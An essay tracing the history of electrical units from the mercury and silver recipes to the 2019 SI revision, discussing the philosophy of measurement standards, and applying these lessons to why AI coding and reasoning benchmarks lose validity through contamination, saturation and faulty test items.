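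Silsbee thought the most important reason for dropping the international units was perhaps the spread of electrical methods through the rest of science. A chemist who wants to know how much heat a reaction gives off can calibrate the apparatus with an electric heater, whose energy is easy to measure. But if the electrical joule differs from the mechanical joule, the chemist has to correct the result. The American international joule was 165 ppm larger than the absolute one, and such measurements had long been precise enough for the difference to matter. Physicists had the same difficulty in measuring quantities such as the charge of the electron, and they expected the confusion to spread to other fields as measurements improved.

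Of these reasons, only the physical limits of the recipes support premise 1. A later history, *The Ampere and Electrical Standards* (Elmquist, Cage and colleagues, 2001), gives the premise more support. It reports that by 1929 the international committee considered the existing definitions too inaccurate for science, and that national laboratories were finding it harder and harder to base their units on independent measurements of mercury and silver. It also quotes H. L. Curtis, a physicist at the Bureau, who observed in 1944 that no national laboratory had re-established its ohm from mercury in the previous two decades. But laboratories may have stopped either because the work was too difficult or because good coils and a postal service had made it unnecessary.

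Documents from the time give both kinds of reason. In June 1928 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers passed a resolution in favour of absolute units. Its first complaint was that the international ohm and volt differed from the absolute units by about a twentieth of one per cent, but it also complained that the mercury and silver standards had "serious limitations". The following year an international advisory committee recommended the change to put electrical measurement on a basis "free from arbitrary characteristics". That reason would apply even if the standards were perfectly reproducible.

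### Two alternatives

*Historical context of the SI* reports a unanimous desire by 1933 to replace the international units, but the German laboratory had reservations about how and when to do it. In a memorandum of the late 1920s, its physicist H. von Steinwehr accepted the theoretical advantages of absolute units but worried that the transition would be inconvenient. The Germans proposed first measuring the ratios between the two systems, then defining each unit as the absolute unit multiplied by its ratio. The ohm would have been permanently fixed at about 1.0005 absolute ohms. No instrument would have needed a new value, but scientists would have had to keep making the corrections they wanted to eliminate.

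In 1946 the German laboratory still wanted to wait until it could check the ratios itself. It had moved from Berlin to Weida to escape the bombing, and the international committee did not expect it to contribute for a very long time. The Germans also feared that the ratios would soon need correcting. The committee answered that it would use the ratios only once. If later experiments gave better values, laboratories would adjust the numbers assigned to their coils and cells without changing the units.

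At a meeting in Chicago in 1933, G. A. Campbell proposed defining the ohm by a particular resistor, which the BIPM would keep alongside the metre and the kilogram, and deriving the other electrical units from it. This would have replaced a reproducible standard with an artefact standard. The idea had some merit at the time because the Bureau's newest coils, in sealed double-walled containers, were very stable. In one group, even the worst coil drifted by only about 0.1 ppm a year relative to the others.

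The laws of electromagnetism contain a constant, the permeability of space, which links currents to the forces between them. The absolute system fixes its value by agreement. Under Campbell's scheme, scientists would have had to measure it in terms of the resistor, and would have found it about 0.05 per cent below the agreed value. If the resistor then drifted, this property of empty space would have appeared to change from year to year. The international physics union's committee on units rejected Campbell's scheme. Giovanni Giorgi, an Italian engineer, put forward a similar one, and the international committee turned down both in 1935.

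### Measuring the ohm and the ampere in absolute terms

The international committee had hoped to introduce the new units in 1935, but nobody knew their ratios to the old ones accurately enough. The committee postponed the change to 1940, and the war then delayed it further. Finding the ratios required two kinds of experiment, one for the ohm and one for the ampere.

Experiments on the ohm relied on coils whose electrical behaviour physicists could calculate from their dimensions. When the current in one coil changes, it produces a voltage in a second coil nearby. The strength of this effect is the *mutual inductance*, M, which depends on the shape and size of the coils and on the permeability of space. In the Wenner method, which the Bureau used, a current I flows through the unknown resistance R and through the first coil. A rotating switch reverses the current in the coil twice in every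 cycle, and each reversal changes it by 2I. A second switch makes all the resulting pulses in the second coil point the same way. At n cycles a second, their average voltage is 4nMI. When this balances the voltage across the resistance,

IR = 4nMI, so R = 4nM

The size of the current drops out, and the resistance follows from a frequency and the dimensions of the coils.

Those dimensions were the difficult part. For a related method, Bureau staff wound 1,000 turns of wire into a groove on a glass cylinder about a metre long and measured it repeatedly along its length. Magnetic materials nearby would have disturbed the result, so the Bureau fitted that end of the building with bronze plumbing and lead window weights. British and American laboratories used four methods in all:

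| Method | Laboratory | Absolute ohms in one international ohm |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 1937 | British | 1.000499 |
| Campbell, 1937 | British | 1.000505 |
| Self-inductor, 1936–38 | American | 1.000472 |
| Wenner, 1948 | American | 1.000484 |

The highest and lowest values differ by 33 ppm. All four methods depended on accurately wound coils, but used them so differently that Silsbee thought they had probably eliminated most of the systematic errors. The Wenner method's result came after the committee had fixed the ratio, and it agreed well.

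To measure a current, researchers used a current balance. For the same current I in a fixed and a moving coil, the force between them is I² multiplied by the rate at which their mutual inductance changes with distance. If the force balances the weight of a mass m, then

I² × dM/dx = mg

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A current stops when the experiment does, so the result has to go into something more lasting. As the National Bureau of Standards' *Extension and Dissemination of the Electrical and Magnetic Units* (1952) explains, the same current passed through a known resistance, and the researchers compared the resulting voltage with a standard cell. The cell then preserved the result as a value in absolute volts.

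Three such measurements, one British and two American, agreed to within 7 ppm. But the Bureau had tried several combinations of fixed and moving coils in its balance, and the results from these agreed much less well. In absolute terms, the American ampere appeared to be 26 ppm too small with one combination and 171 ppm too small with another. This difference of 145 ppm was far larger than the random errors, and nobody could explain it. Silsbee admitted that the close agreement between the three published values might be luck, and called for a radically different method.

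The Pellat balance measures the twisting force on a small coil inside a large one. NIST's *Absolute Determination of the Ampere* reports that in 1958 this balance gave a value only 5 ppm from that of the older type of balance. The two experiments showed that the ampere the Bureau had used since 1948 was within about 13 ppm of its definition.

In 1948, however, the 145 ppm was still unexplained. It was about as large as the 151 ppm excess from filter paper that had troubled the delegates in Washington in 1910. If metrologists had only wanted an ampere that different apparatus would reproduce exactly, they would have had little reason to prefer the current balance. For the ohm, the mercury recipe had arguably done better than the absolute methods, since columns in six countries had agreed to about 20 ppm.

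### How much the units changed

In October 1946 the international committee fixed the ratios:

1 mean international ohm = 1.00049 absolute ohms

1 mean international volt = 1.00034 absolute volts

Nobody had measured the volt directly in absolute terms. As NIST explains, the ratio for the volt came from those for the ohm and the ampere. These were 1.00049 for the ohm and 0.99985 for the ampere, so by Ohm's law the ratio for the volt was 1.00049 × 0.99985 = 1.00034. The value of a Weston cell changed from 1.01830 international volts to 1.01865 absolute volts.

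The ohm therefore changed by 490 ppm, about 25 times the disagreement between the mercury columns. That gap is too large for poor reproducibility to explain, and it came from the column length the Chicago congress had chosen. A committee could have removed it by shortening the column by half a millimetre and keeping the same cross-section. The American engineers had considered corrected values of this kind in 1928, but argued against them even as a temporary measure because another set of units would cause confusion. They preferred absolute units, which they thought would end the repeated proposals for revision.

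Premise 1 is wrong about the ohm. It is partly right about the ampere, because the silver recipe was never complete and its results depended on the apparatus. Metrologists dropped the international units mainly because they did not match the mechanical units, at a time when few laboratories still needed a recipe. The faults of the silver voltameter strengthened the case for dropping them.

Metrologists gave up a set of written procedures in 1948, so as a precedent for AI benchmarks, the change would have to support something other than replacing objects with written procedures.

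### After 1 January 1948

The change caused little trouble. The Bureau announced it in May 1947, and *Electrical and photometric units changed* (1947), a notice for engineers, explained that it would noticeably affect only high-precision measurements. Throughout 1947 the Bureau's certificates gave precise values in the old units with their equivalents in the new ones, and in 1948 it reversed the arrangement. A coil certified at 100 ohms became one of 100.0495 ohms, because the American ohm differed slightly from the international mean. The General Conference on Weights and Measures formally approved the new units in October 1948, nine months after they had come into force. A US law put them on a clear basis in July 1950, according to *Congress establishes new values for electrical and photometric units* (1950).

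In 1952 the National Bureau of Standards still maintained its ohm with 10 coils and its volt with 25 cells, and still assumed that the average of each group stayed constant between comparisons. Absolute measurements had replaced the mercury and silver measurements used on those four occasions to check whether the average had moved. Elmquist and colleagues describe one such check, which showed that the average of the Bureau's ten coils had changed by no more than 1 ppm between 1938 and 1948.

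The coils were nevertheless all drifting in the same direction. In the 1980s the Bureau began to compare its ohm with a new standard based on quantum physics. Over five years of measurements, it found that the American ohm was shrinking by at least 0.053 ppm a year. The ohms of other countries, which also depended on coils, were drifting at similar rates.

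## What a constant adds to a definition

According to premise 2, the units of 1948 depended on no particular object and ended drift. The American ohm kept shrinking for decades after 1948 because it was still maintained with metal coils, which counts against the claim about drift. The claim about objects could still be true if the definition itself no longer depended on them.

### Two wires and a metal cylinder

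The definition of the ampere that came into force in 1948 uses the force between two wires. If two long, thin wires lie parallel in a vacuum at a distance d, and each carries a current I, the force on each metre of wire is

F/L = μ₀I² / (2πd)

Here μ₀ is the *magnetic constant*, or permeability of space. According to *Historical context of the SI*, the ampere was the steady current that would produce a force of 2 × 10⁻⁷ newtons per metre between infinitely long wires one metre apart. Putting I = 1 and d = 1 into the formula gives μ₀ = 4π × 10⁻⁷ newtons per ampere squared, so the definition fixes the value of a constant, although it is worded like the description of an apparatus.

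Nobody can build infinitely long wires, so laboratories used current balances, which required a known mass. In the American balance of 1958, as Elmquist and colleagues describe it, a mass of about 1.48 grams balanced the force on the small coil. The value of that mass in kilograms depended on a chain of comparisons that ended at the platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris.

The ampere therefore depended on the cylinder. If the cylinder lost 0.025 ppm of its mass, the newton would shrink by the same proportion. The force between the wires varies with the square of the current, so the ampere and the volt would each shrink by half as much, about 0.0125 ppm. The ohm would not change. Nobody could have noticed in 1958, because the Bureau's absolute measurements of the ampere were uncertain by about 5 ppm.

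The metre was also still defined by a metal bar in 1948, and the second was a fraction of the day, which depends on the Earth's rotation. The first claim in premise 2 is therefore false if read strictly, because the absolute units depended on three particular objects. They still had an advantage over the international units because mechanical measurements depended on the same three objects, so the electrical and mechanical joules were now equal by definition.

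### Standards from quantum physics

In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could cross a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. When microwaves of frequency f fall on such a junction, the voltage across it forms a series of equal steps:

V = nf / K_J

where n is a whole number. K_J, the *Josephson constant*, equals 2e/h, where e is the elementary charge (the size of the charge on one electron) and h is the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The voltage of a Weston cell depends on its chemistry and temperature, but a Josephson voltage depends only on a count, a frequency and two constants.

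A single junction produces very little. K_J is about 483,597.9 gigahertz (GHz) per volt, so at 75 GHz each step is only 155 microvolts. Early devices gave 5 to 10 millivolts, and comparing these with a cell of 1.018 volts limited the accuracy. By 1985 the American and German laboratories had arrays of about 1,500 junctions in series that gave one volt. Suppose that such an array runs at 75 GHz and its junctions together stand on 6,448 steps, a little over four each. The voltage is

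V = 6,448 × 75 / 483,597.9 = 1.0000043 volts

Lowering the frequency to 74.99967 GHz would bring it to one volt, and laboratories can measure frequency extremely well.

Klaus von Klitzing discovered the corresponding standard for the ohm in Grenoble on the night of 4 February 1980. He was working with devices that confine electrons to a thin sheet. When a current flows along the sheet in a magnetic field, a voltage appears across it. Dividing this voltage by the current gives a resistance, which normally rises in proportion to the field. In a strong field and near absolute zero, it instead stays level over a range of fields, then moves to another level. The values of these plateaus are

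R = R_K / i

where i is a whole number and R_K, the *von Klitzing constant*, equals h/e², or about 25,812.8 ohms. The plateaus for i = 2 and i = 4 are at about 12,906.4 and 6,453.2 ohms. This is the *quantum Hall effect*.

### One constant, four volts

To use a junction as a voltage standard, a laboratory needs a value for K_J, and before 2019 scientists had to measure it. In the 1970s an international committee recommended 483,594 GHz per volt, but the United States, France and the Soviet Union used other values. The United States had chosen 483,593.42 GHz per volt so that its volt would not jump when it switched from cells to junctions in July 1972. The American volt therefore differed from the recommended one by 1.2 ppm, although both came from the same effect. Taylor (1989), in *New Measurements Standards for 1990*, counted four such standards in use.

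Better experiments then showed that the recommended value was about 8 ppm too low. Laboratories that shared this value could have compared their junctions with one another indefinitely without finding the error. To find it, they needed experiments that connected electrical quantities with mechanical ones, for example by comparing electrical power with mechanical power.

On 1 January 1990 national laboratories adopted common values of 483,597.9 GHz per volt for K_J and 25,812.807 ohms for R_K. The change made the American volt larger by 9.264 ppm and the American ohm by 1.69 ppm. Belecki, Dziuba and colleagues (1989), in *Guidelines for Implementing the New Representations of the Volt and Ohm*, warned that thousands of standards and instruments would need adjusting. For instance, the value of a cell labelled 1.018123 volts became about 1.018114 volts. Users of voltmeters accurate to 50 ppm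 or better were to adjust them as soon as practical, while those with meters worse than 100 ppm could ignore the change. The guidelines were so detailed because a decrease of 8.4 ppm in 1969 had caused considerable difficulty, and many people had handled it incorrectly.

The definitions of the volt and the ohm did not change in 1990, so Belecki and colleagues called the new standards "representations" of the units. Two good Josephson standards could agree with each other far more closely than anyone could relate either of them to the defined volt. The international committee put the uncertainty in relating the representations to the defined units at 0.4 ppm for the volt and 0.2 ppm for the ohm.

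### The revision of 2019

On 20 May 2019, a revision of the International System of Units removed this gap by fixing the values of the constants. The elementary charge became exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and the Planck constant exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A coulomb is the charge that one ampere carries in one second, so an ampere is now a flow of about 6.24 × 10¹⁸ elementary charges a second. The Planck constant, together with the definitions of the metre and the second, now defines the kilogram in place of the metal cylinder.

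With e and h exact, K_J and R_K are exact too. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019), the official guide to realizing the electrical units, gives K_J to 15 digits, starting 483,597.8484. The volt became 0.107 ppm smaller and the ohm 0.018 ppm smaller. The imaginary array running at 75 GHz produces the same voltage as before, but that voltage is now 1.0000044 volts instead of 1.0000043. Both corrections were well within the uncertainties the committee had stated about thirty years earlier, and thousands of times smaller than the changes of 1948.

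Fixing e and h meant giving up the exact value of the magnetic constant, which laboratories now have to measure. As BIPM explains, it follows from

μ₀ = 2αh / (ce²)

where c is the speed of light and α, the *fine-structure constant*, is a pure number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. The first recommended value of μ₀ was 0.0002 ppm above the old one, with an uncertainty of about the same size. Metrologists can choose which constants to fix, but they cannot fix all of them, because the value of α does not depend on the choice of units.

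### Four conditions

The history of electrical standards suggests that a constant must meet four conditions to serve as the basis of a unit. The most obvious is that it must be the same everywhere. In 1968 the physicist John Clarke applied the same microwaves to pairs of junctions made from different superconductors and found that their voltages agreed to one part in 10⁸. By 1983 another group had tested two kinds of junction to two parts in 10¹⁶. Josephson standards in different countries also agree to better than 0.1 ppm, according to comparisons since 1991 reported in *Standards for the SI Base Units*, a page from Japan's national laboratory, the NMIJ.

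Agreement alone isn't enough, as the German laboratory found when all its Clark cells agreed because they shared one sample of mercurous sulphate. A well-tested theory must also link the constant to the quantity people want to measure. Josephson derived his formula before anyone had observed the effect, and other physicists later argued from basic principles that it must be exact. BIPM still describes K_J = 2e/h as an assumption, though one with strong support from experiment and theory. The delegates in Chicago had no comparable theory for calculating the length of a mercury column with a resistance of one absolute ohm, so they had to take it from absolute measurements.

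Independent methods of realizing the unit must also agree. For the ohm, the main alternative to the quantum Hall effect is a type of capacitor, a device that stores charge. In 1956 two Australian physicists, Thompson and Lampard, showed that its capacitance depends only on its length and on constants. By 1974, six years before von Klitzing's discovery, the American laboratory had used one to determine the ohm to 0.03 ppm. The capacitor doesn't use a thin sheet of electrons, so an error in the quantum Hall theory would be unlikely to affect both methods. For the ampere, a laboratory can combine a Josephson voltage with a quantum Hall resistance, or use a device that moves electrons one at a time, although these single-electron devices often have larger uncertainties.

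Finally, the thing measured must not be able to alter the constant. Weston cells did not fully meet this condition, because even a slight current could disturb them, so a careless comparison could change the standard. Measuring a battery does not change the charge of the electron, so electrical metrologists can take the condition for granted. People who test AI models cannot, because a model may have trained on the questions.

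The old recipes only partly met these conditions, because different voltameters gave different masses of silver and the mix of isotopes in natural mercury may vary from place to place.

### Can a standard be wrong about itself?

An object that defined a unit could apparently never drift from that unit. When the official copies of the prototype kilogram turned out to have grown heavier relative to it, the definition taken literally implied that only the copies had changed.

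Ludwig Wittgenstein had discussed the same puzzle in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he wrote that the standard metre in Paris was the one thing nobody could say was one metre long or was not one metre long. The philosopher W. J. Pollock defends this view. Measuring a length means finding its ratio to a standard, so we learn nothing by measuring the standard against itself. Calling the bar "one metre long" labels it rather than reporting a measurement.

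Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*. His argument, as Speaks (2018) explains in *The contingent a priori*, depends on a distinction between fixing what a word refers to and giving its meaning. Suppose somebody uses the length of a stick S at a time t₀ to fix what "one metre" refers to. From then on, "one metre" names that length, even when people talk about what might have happened. If someone had heated the stick just before t₀, it would have been longer than one metre at t₀. So S was one metre long at t₀, but it might not have been. Yet the person who introduced the term seems to know that S was one metre long at t₀ without measuring anything. Kripke concluded that some truths are both contingent (they could have been false) and knowable in advance of experience.

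Other philosophers doubt the last step. Nathan Salmon argues that someone who doesn't know how long the stick is can learn only ratios from it, and so never learns how long anything is. Pollock answers that ratios are all there is to know about length. In *Naming and Non-necessity*, Salmon (2020) returns to the question and considers a revised example that Kripke devised to meet such doubts. Salmon notes that Kripke himself conceded in lectures in 1986 that the stick was not a "pure case" of fixing a word's reference by description.

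The date is the detail in Kripke's example that matters for drift. If "one metre" names the length that the stick had at t₀, the stick can be longer or shorter than a metre the next day. The definition of the kilogram had no date, so the prototype was always exactly one kilogram, and the mass that "kilogram" referred to could change from year to year as the prototype's mass changed.

*On the Measurability of Measurement Standards* (Maguire and Maguire, 2018) argues that metrologists are entitled to ask the empirical question of whether a standard has drifted. Maguire and Maguire imagine a dictator who makes the length of his beard the standard of length. The beard is always the right length by definition, but bridges built using it as the measure may fall down. People choose stable standards because they want measurements to predict what will happen, and a standard that is correct by definition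 can still make those predictions unreliable. The international conference that replaced the metre bar in 1960 said that the bar did not define the metre accurately enough for the needs of the time.

According to Maguire and Maguire, the BIPM inferred from the comparison that the prototype was probably losing mass. The inference is reasonable, since a change in one object is a simpler explanation than similar changes in many copies. It isn't conclusive, because the copies were made of the same alloy and could have gained mass together, just as a group of coils can drift together. A constant that does not depend on the prototype would be a better check. If the prototype had lost 0.025 ppm, physicists measuring the Planck constant in kilograms would have found it 0.025 ppm larger, provided they could measure it that accurately.

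The 2019 definitions fix the numerical value of the Planck constant, just as the earlier definition fixed the mass of the prototype kilogram. But if electromagnetism became stronger or weaker, the fine-structure constant α would change, and laboratories would measure a different value for the magnetic constant. The case for the new definitions therefore rests on evidence that the constants are stable, not on the fact that their numerical values are fixed.

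### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

All these checks compare a standard with something people think is more reliable. This raises a general difficulty that philosophers call the *coordination problem*: how can anyone check a method of measuring a quantity without already being able to measure it?

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines the problem through the history of thermometers. A mercury thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test this, someone would have to record the height of the mercury at a series of known temperatures, which requires a thermometer. Using a different liquid doesn't help, because different liquids give different readings. In one comparison that Chang reproduces, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are all calibrated to read 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling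 point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) reviews the traditional answers. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. His view leaves out the experiments that guided this choice in practice. Percy Bridgman, another physicist, proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light pulses would strictly be two different quantities. One drawback is that this makes every measuring operation automatically reliable.

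In the nineteenth century the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that does not require a trusted thermometer. He built thermometers of the same type in different ways and checked whether they agreed. If they gave different readings in the same bath, at most one could be right, and the type was unsuitable as a standard. Air thermometers did best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, a summary of Chang's account, stresses that this was not final proof, since there is always something else to vary. The Washington committee used the same kind of test in 1910, when it passed one current through ten voltameters.

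Chang's own solution is *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use a rough standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People first judged heat by touch. Then they made instruments that showed which of two things was hotter, and in some cases they used these to correct what they felt. Caves, for example, feel cooler in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. Numbered thermometers came later. The volt has a similar history. In 1968 physicists measured 2e/h by comparing Josephson voltages with Weston cells, and four years later the American laboratory was using Josephson voltages to assign values to its Weston cells.

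Defining a unit by a constant of nature does not remove the problem. Eran Tal argues in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011) that a unit's definition does not completely settle what the unit refers to. The second is defined by an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory has. Scientists use theoretical models to estimate how far each real clock departs from this ideal, and correct its reading. They then check whether the corrected clocks agree within their stated uncertainties. World time is calculated afterwards by averaging many atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have fitted previous averages well.

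One objection is that clocks or voltmeters could all agree and still be wrong. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises this worry about common bias, and the history of electrical units supports it. Laboratories shared an error of 8 ppm in the Josephson constant for years, and in the 1940s two wrong estimates of the American ohm's drift agreed closely. Agreement between methods is good evidence only to the extent that they could have gone wrong in different ways.

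Philosophers also disagree about whether better standards bring us closer to the truth. Chang doubts that they do, because nobody can compare a temperature scale with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's account of how standards develop but rejects this conclusion. He points to Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops, where the same jittering was a source of error. They made different theoretical assumptions but obtained similar values for the constant. Isaac concludes that such a value describes a stable feature of the world, even if the theories about it later change.

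This argument seems strong for electrical constants, where the methods are varied and precise, but it may not apply to every quantity. Tal doubts that repeated refinement can settle how to measure well-being with questionnaires, because ethical judgements also affect which questions are appropriate.

### The verdict on premise 2

Premise 2 is false for the units that replaced the old ones in 1948. Their definitions depended on a metal cylinder, a metal bar and the rotation of the Earth, and laboratories maintained the units with coils and cells that drifted. Since 2019 the electrical definitions have not depended on any particular object, so the first claim is now true.

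The second claim is true only of the definitions. Many laboratories still carry voltages from place to place with electronic devices called Zener references. These are sturdier than standard cells but noisier, and they are sensitive to temperature, humidity and air pressure. When one drifts, measurements made with it are wrong until somebody compares it with a Josephson standard. Its drift doesn't change the volt, whereas a drift shared by the Bureau's cells used to change the American volt.

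The methods for realizing a unit also need revision. BIPM's *Practical realization of the definition of some important units* keeps these methods separate from the definitions so that committees can revise the methods more often. Its current guides for the kilogram and the metre date from 2021 and 2026, although the metre has been defined on the same basis since 1983.

Even a definition based on a constant may need to be replaced. According to BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*, some clocks that use visible light now have systematic uncertainties a hundred times smaller than those of the best caesium clocks. The caesium definition therefore limits the accuracy of frequency measurements, and metrologists plan to replace it. They can tell that the new clocks are better only by comparing them with one another.

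## How AI benchmarks lose their meaning

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that AI benchmarks and the old electrical units fail in relevantly similar ways. Evaluators often give several reasons at once for retiring a benchmark. Four faults need to be considered separately, because only some of them are drift and they have different remedies.

### Four faults

Contamination is hard to avoid once a benchmark is public. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that tasks, discussions of them, reference solutions and leaderboard results can all enter training data. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), removing exact copies of the questions isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data may still lead a model to the answer. Contamination is a form of drift because a score of 70 per cent indicates less ability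 as more items leak, even though the items themselves stay the same.

A saturated benchmark has run out of harder items, which is different from drift. If a model passes 99 of 100 sound items that it has never seen, the score means the same whenever the test takes place. Contamination can bring saturation on sooner by raising scores, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes, and saturation can draw attention to bad items. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how high scores on CORE-Bench prompted a closer look, which led to a corrected version and to 19 new tasks that extend to fields such as physics.

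An item is faulty if its marking rejects correct work or accepts wrong work. Most faulty items have been faulty since their benchmark came out, so they bias its scores without making them drift. But they matter more as models improve. If 5 items in 100 are impossible, they account for 5 of the 60 failures of a model that scores 40, and all 5 failures of a model that scores 95. A few items go bad with age, which is drift of the same kind as a corroding coil's. The notes to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* record the removal of outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025.

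Changes to the software that runs or marks a benchmark also alter what a score means. When Epoch AI re-ran models on SWE-bench Verified with its upgraded scaffold, their scores rose significantly. Developers have also used different subsets of the benchmark's 500 items. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Drift from a software change is manageable because the evaluator knows when the change happened and can run the old models again. The revaluation of the American volt on 1 January 1911 was a similar step.

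### A simple model of leakage

Suppose that a model would pass a share p of a benchmark's items if it had seen none of them, and that it knows a share c by heart. It passes every item it knows, and passes the others at its usual rate. Its score is

S = c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

If three successive models all have p = 0.5, but c rises from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, their scores will be 50, 55 and 65 per cent. This looks like progress, although ability has not changed.

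Leakage adds c(1 − p) to a model's score. This is more for weaker models, so leakage also narrows the gaps between models. With c = 0.3, models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 score 0.65 and 0.79, and a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. If only the weaker model was trained on the leaked items, the ranking can reverse. An uncontaminated model with p = 0.6 scores 0.60 and ranks below the contaminated model with p = 0.5, which scores 0.65.

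Anyone who knew c could recover the true success rate from

p = (S − c) / (1 − c)

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an attempt to measure c for four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked if the model then wrote out the whole item and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of the items, in one case including the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent.

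The table below shows ERNIE's results, in per cent, on HumanEval, OpenBookQA (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Items recited | Score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the remaining items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

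Marking every recited item wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because it gives no credit for items the model could have solved anyway. On these three benchmarks, ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it did not recite. This could be because it was able to solve most of the items without having seen them, or because it had also seen the remaining ones but could not reproduce them word for word.

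The GSM8K row also shows a weakness in the simple formula. With S = 0.912 and c = 0.801, it gives p = 0.56, far below the 86 per cent that ERNIE scored on the remaining items. The formula assumes that a model never fails an item it can recite, but ERNIE failed about 8 per cent of them. When c is large, even a low failure rate on those items causes a large error in p.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

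SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Its tests, which are hidden from the model, come from the changes that originally fixed each problem. Programmers had written many of these tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests could reject other fixes that worked. To remove problems with such tests, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI therefore audited the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the items. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required solutions to match details of the original fix. For example, the tests for an item on pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function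 called "get_annotation". That name is not in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts the number of faulty items at about 82, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. OpenAI had audited only items that its model often failed, leaving the other 362 unexamined. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500. It used two language models to check, from the description and the tests, whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 items, or 23 per cent. On items that people had already judged, the pair caught 89 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the good ones. The 30 best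 public submissions solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged items and 88 per cent of the others.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged items, and re-marked 2,186 solutions that had failed. Sixty-one per cent now passed, enough to raise some scores by 12 points, though the looser tests may have accepted some wrong solutions. When they made the model loosen the tests for items that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed solutions passed.

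OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the items over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix, including the line numbers, from an item's identifier alone. These examples prove exposure, but they don't establish the share c.

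Contamination matters most on faulty items. If nobody could solve an item from its description, p is close to zero and a pass probably comes from memory or a lucky guess. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found a similar pattern in SWE-Milestone, another programming benchmark. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the model could not have inferred. The affected parts failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar unaffected parts. Such tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, though removing the tests hardly changed the ranking.

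### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination first among the problems the benchmark was meant to address. The public part has 731 tasks, which are longer and more fully described than those in SWE-bench Verified. Leading models that had scored above 70 per cent on the older benchmark scored about 23 per cent on the new one. Some of that drop reflects harder tasks rather than less contamination, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cautions. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too when it recommended the benchmark in February 2026, but no model had reproduced a complete fix.

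Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Greater ability may not explain the whole rise, because the test conditions also changed. GPT-5 was among the leading models at the benchmark's launch, with a score of about 23 per cent. Scale AI later listed it at 36.3 per cent, with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns per task.

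In OpenAI's audit of an AI coding benchmark, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each one and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

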